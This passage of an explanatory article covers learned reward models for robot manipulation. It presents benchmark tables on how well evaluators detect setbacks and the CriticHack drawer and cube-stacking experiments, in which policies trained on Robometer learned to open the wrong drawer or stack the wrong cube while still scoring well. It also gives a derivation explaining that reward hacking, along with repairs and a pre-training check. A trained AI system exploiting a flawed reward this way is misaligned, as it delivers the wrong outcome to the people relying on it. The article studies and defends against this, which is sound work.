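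The table covers four of them. The first column gives the share of runs in the top tenth by final score that completed the task. The other two columns cover *falls*, moments when progress on the task reversed, measured at one-second steps.

| Evaluator | Top tenth that were complete | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 93% | 4% | 21% |
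| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| Random choice | 47% | – | 10% |

All four are useful for picking out good finished runs, for example to choose which recordings to clone, but none reliably detects setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely reports a fall that didn't happen but misses three out of four that did, while most of the falls Flora-Rewarder reports are not real.

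In one run, a robot putting books back knocked the whole shelf over. Five of nine evaluators cut their score to 0.05 or below, but two ended with a higher score than before the shelf fell. At least for the general-purpose models, placing an object in the wrong spot was harder to detect than dropping it. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback, a wrong placement looks like progress until someone checks it against the instruction.

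The low detection rates overstate the problem somewhat. About half of the 1,702 falls mark the end of a failed attempt, where the labelling rules remove provisional credit, and an evaluator that never gave that credit has none to remove. Only 66 falls follow the loss of something the robot had achieved. Robometer detected 55% of those, but all 66 come from just seven runs.

A common test of reward models misses this weakness because it measures only how closely the scores in successful videos correlate with elapsed time. A clock would get a perfect 1 without using the video, and RoboReward gets 0.81 despite detecting only 4% of falls.

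No evaluator in the study had a way to indicate that the camera view was too poor to judge the task. On 22 videos with no useful view of the task, six of seven general-purpose models reported progress at 55% to 99% of steps when comparing two frames at a time, partly because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant on these views, which is a sensible response. The models built for robots also always return a score, so a low score could mean either that the robot failed or that its arm blocked the view. Extra cameras helped most of the robot models that could accept several views.

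Based on these results, an engineer might well choose Robometer to train a policy. It ranked finished runs well and seldom gave full credit for the wrong result. The benchmark includes 34 failed runs in which the robot moved without the required effect or broke a condition of the task, for instance by using the wrong object. Robometer gave only about three of them a final score as high as that of a typical completed run.

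### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the HIL-SERL team) trained policies on Robometer and measured the results with data that Robometer did not receive. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The study counted three outcomes: success, a *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot pulled the upper drawer further open and didn't complete the task, and any other failure.

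Each training run started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations, which then practised for 5,040 attempts. The reward was Robometer's probability of success at the end of each attempt. For comparison, other runs used as their reward the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The policies trained in simulation were then tested on a real arm and cabinet, without further practice. The last row uses a repair that puts other objects back in place before scoring.

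| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with the repair | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

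In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the rise in failures. Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs and in three more that the team added later. Training on the simulator's measurement instead raised success at least as much and hardly changed the wrong-object rate, so the additional wrong-object failures came from the Robometer reward and not from the task or the training method.

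Each kind of policy ran 120 trials on the real arm. The wrong-object rate was 14.2 points higher after training on Robometer than after training on the simulator's measurement (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). The gain in success on the real arm was too small to be certain. The trials show that a fault learned in simulation can carry over to hardware, which is a slightly weaker result than seeing the fault arise during training on a real robot.

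These findings are consistent with the reported link between accurate scores and better policies, because success did rise. They also show that a success rate can leave out how a robot fails. Stopping short of the cabinet is less of a nuisance than opening the wrong drawer, but both count equally as failures.

### Why both outcomes grew

Robometer looked accurate on the starting policy's runs. If someone picked one success and one failure at random, the success had the higher score 85% of the time. For failures other than opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 91%. For wrong-drawer failures it was 54%, barely better than a coin toss. Those made up only 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the total:

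0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Robometer seems to have detected that a drawer was opening but not which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle drawer.

To explain why training then favoured both outcomes, they used a standard result about training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces a run τ, and r(τ) the score of that run. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

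average r(τ) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The *KL divergence* measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the old, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution is

π\*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

To check this, let Z be the sum of π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) over all runs, so that dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals 0 only when π equals π\*. So training multiplies each run's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, much as maximum-entropy IRL makes better paths exponentially more likely.

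Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from a shelf that also holds a jug. It fetches the mug in 15% of runs and the jug in another 15%, and otherwise comes back with nothing. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 15% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.743 | 30% |
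| Jug | 15% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.672 | 27% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.044 | 42% |

The reward model ranks the three outcomes correctly, yet after training the robot fetches the jug almost twice as often as before. Before training, the robot fetched nothing in most runs, so the average score was only 0.37, and fetching either the mug or the jug scores well above that. With a large β, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all runs. In the real drawer task, Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs.

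A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started. In the example, β = 0.1 gives 62% mugs and 37% jugs, and β = 0.02 gives 92% and 8%, because a smaller β increases the effect of the mug's slightly higher score. This doesn't help if the reward model scores the jug higher. With the two scores swapped, the share of mugs rises from 15% to 27% and then 37% as β falls, but then drops to 8%. So a rising success rate early in training doesn't show that the model gives success the highest score.

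Luo and colleagues also saw the collapse when they restricted the policy to choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determined its movements. In one such run on Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Some wrong-object failure became more common in 11 of 20 restricted runs across two tasks and two reward models.

A second task tested the explanation harder. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with another cube as a decoy, and the starting policy chose a cube by its position. Changing that choice would replace a stack of one cube with a stack of the other, so those two outcomes had to be compared with each other, not with the average of all runs. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that stacks of the wrong cube would increase in one of three arrangements. They rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement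 and disappeared in the other two.

The formula assumes that training only changes how often the robot does things it could already do. Training the whole policy network can also create new behaviour, so Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation in that case.

### Low error and high regret

The drawer experiment is an instance of a more general problem, in which a reward model has a low prediction error but still leads to high regret, or lost true reward. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, concerns this problem.

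Suppose, for example, that a reward model gives the right score to 9,990 of 10,000 recorded mug trips. In the other ten, the robot pours the coffee into a plant pot and delivers an empty mug, which should score 0 but scores 1. The average error is only 0.001. But if pouring the coffee away is easier than carrying it level, a policy trained on this model may learn to do it every time, and the household would get no coffee. The average error weights each mistake by how often it occurred in the recordings, and training changes how often it occurs. Skalse and colleagues' definition would count this model as hackable even before a policy is trained on it, but the size of the loss depends on what the robot learns to do.

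McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a related weakness in rewards learned from preferences. In such methods, a policy usually trains alongside the reward model and supplies the clips for comparison. The researchers froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. On a simulated running task, giving the first policy more practice between comparisons improved that policy but made the frozen reward model worse for training new ones.

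One suggested explanation is that the well-practised policy produced mostly good clips, so the reward model saw few examples of the clumsy behaviour that every new policy starts with. In a small two-room environment, averaging five reward models removed the problem, because a single network sometimes gave very high scores to places its data did not cover. These were simple tasks with simulated preferences, but anyone who downloads a general reward model and trains a robot with it is also training a new policy on a frozen reward. A good result with one policy is therefore limited evidence that the reward model will work for another.

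### Failure data, repairs and checks

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need many more recordings of bad behaviour, which laboratories tend to discard or keep private. They tried adding information about failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, but videos of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding scores for each moment of a failure raised it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on a task whose failures nobody has recorded.

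The type of failure in the training data matters as well as the number. Robometer's data already included many failed runs, and its comparisons between tasks trained it to reject videos of the wrong task. The drawer results suggest that it also needed examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

A small classifier for a single task did better than Robometer. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 runs labelled by the simulator, including some by policies that had already trained on a learned reward. Training another drawer policy on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures, while training the same initial policy on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points. Multiplying the two scores was no better than using the classifier alone. HIL-SERL also uses a classifier of this kind, which needs labels for each task, a requirement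 that general models were supposed to avoid.

The repair in the drawer table needs no labels. After each simulated run, the software moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, renders the images again, and gives the new images to Robometer. A robot that opened the upper drawer then gets no credit for it, because the drawer appears not to have moved. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, the repair eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule for the drawers, which gave a reward of 0 whenever an unnamed object moved, did not help either, because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

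This repair requires a simulator and removes only credit that comes from moving the wrong thing. It would do nothing about spilled coffee. It could also hide useful work, such as moving a chair that the instruction doesn't mention but that blocks the robot's way to the table.

For deciding whether a reward model is safe to train on, Luo and colleagues propose a check that applies their explanation directly:

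1. Run the starting policy, between 120 and 512 times in their studies.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. On a real robot, a person can do this from the videos.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Reject the model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace.

The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies that used it, and in seven of them it was made before training. Each study used one of two tasks and a version of Robometer or RoboReward, so the check's accuracy on other tasks and reward models is unknown. Gentler training only slowed the growth in wrong-object failures, so it was not a substitute for changing the reward.

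Someone has to think of a failure before they can label it, and the starting policy has to produce it at least occasionally. Under the formula, a run with zero probability at the start keeps zero probability, but in real training a policy can learn behaviour it never showed at the start. If the hand from 2017 never moved in front of the camera before it began to practise, no recording of its early attempts would have revealed the problem. Luo and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring outcomes during training independently of the reward model. For a household robot, that could mean someone regularly checking how much coffee is left in the mug.
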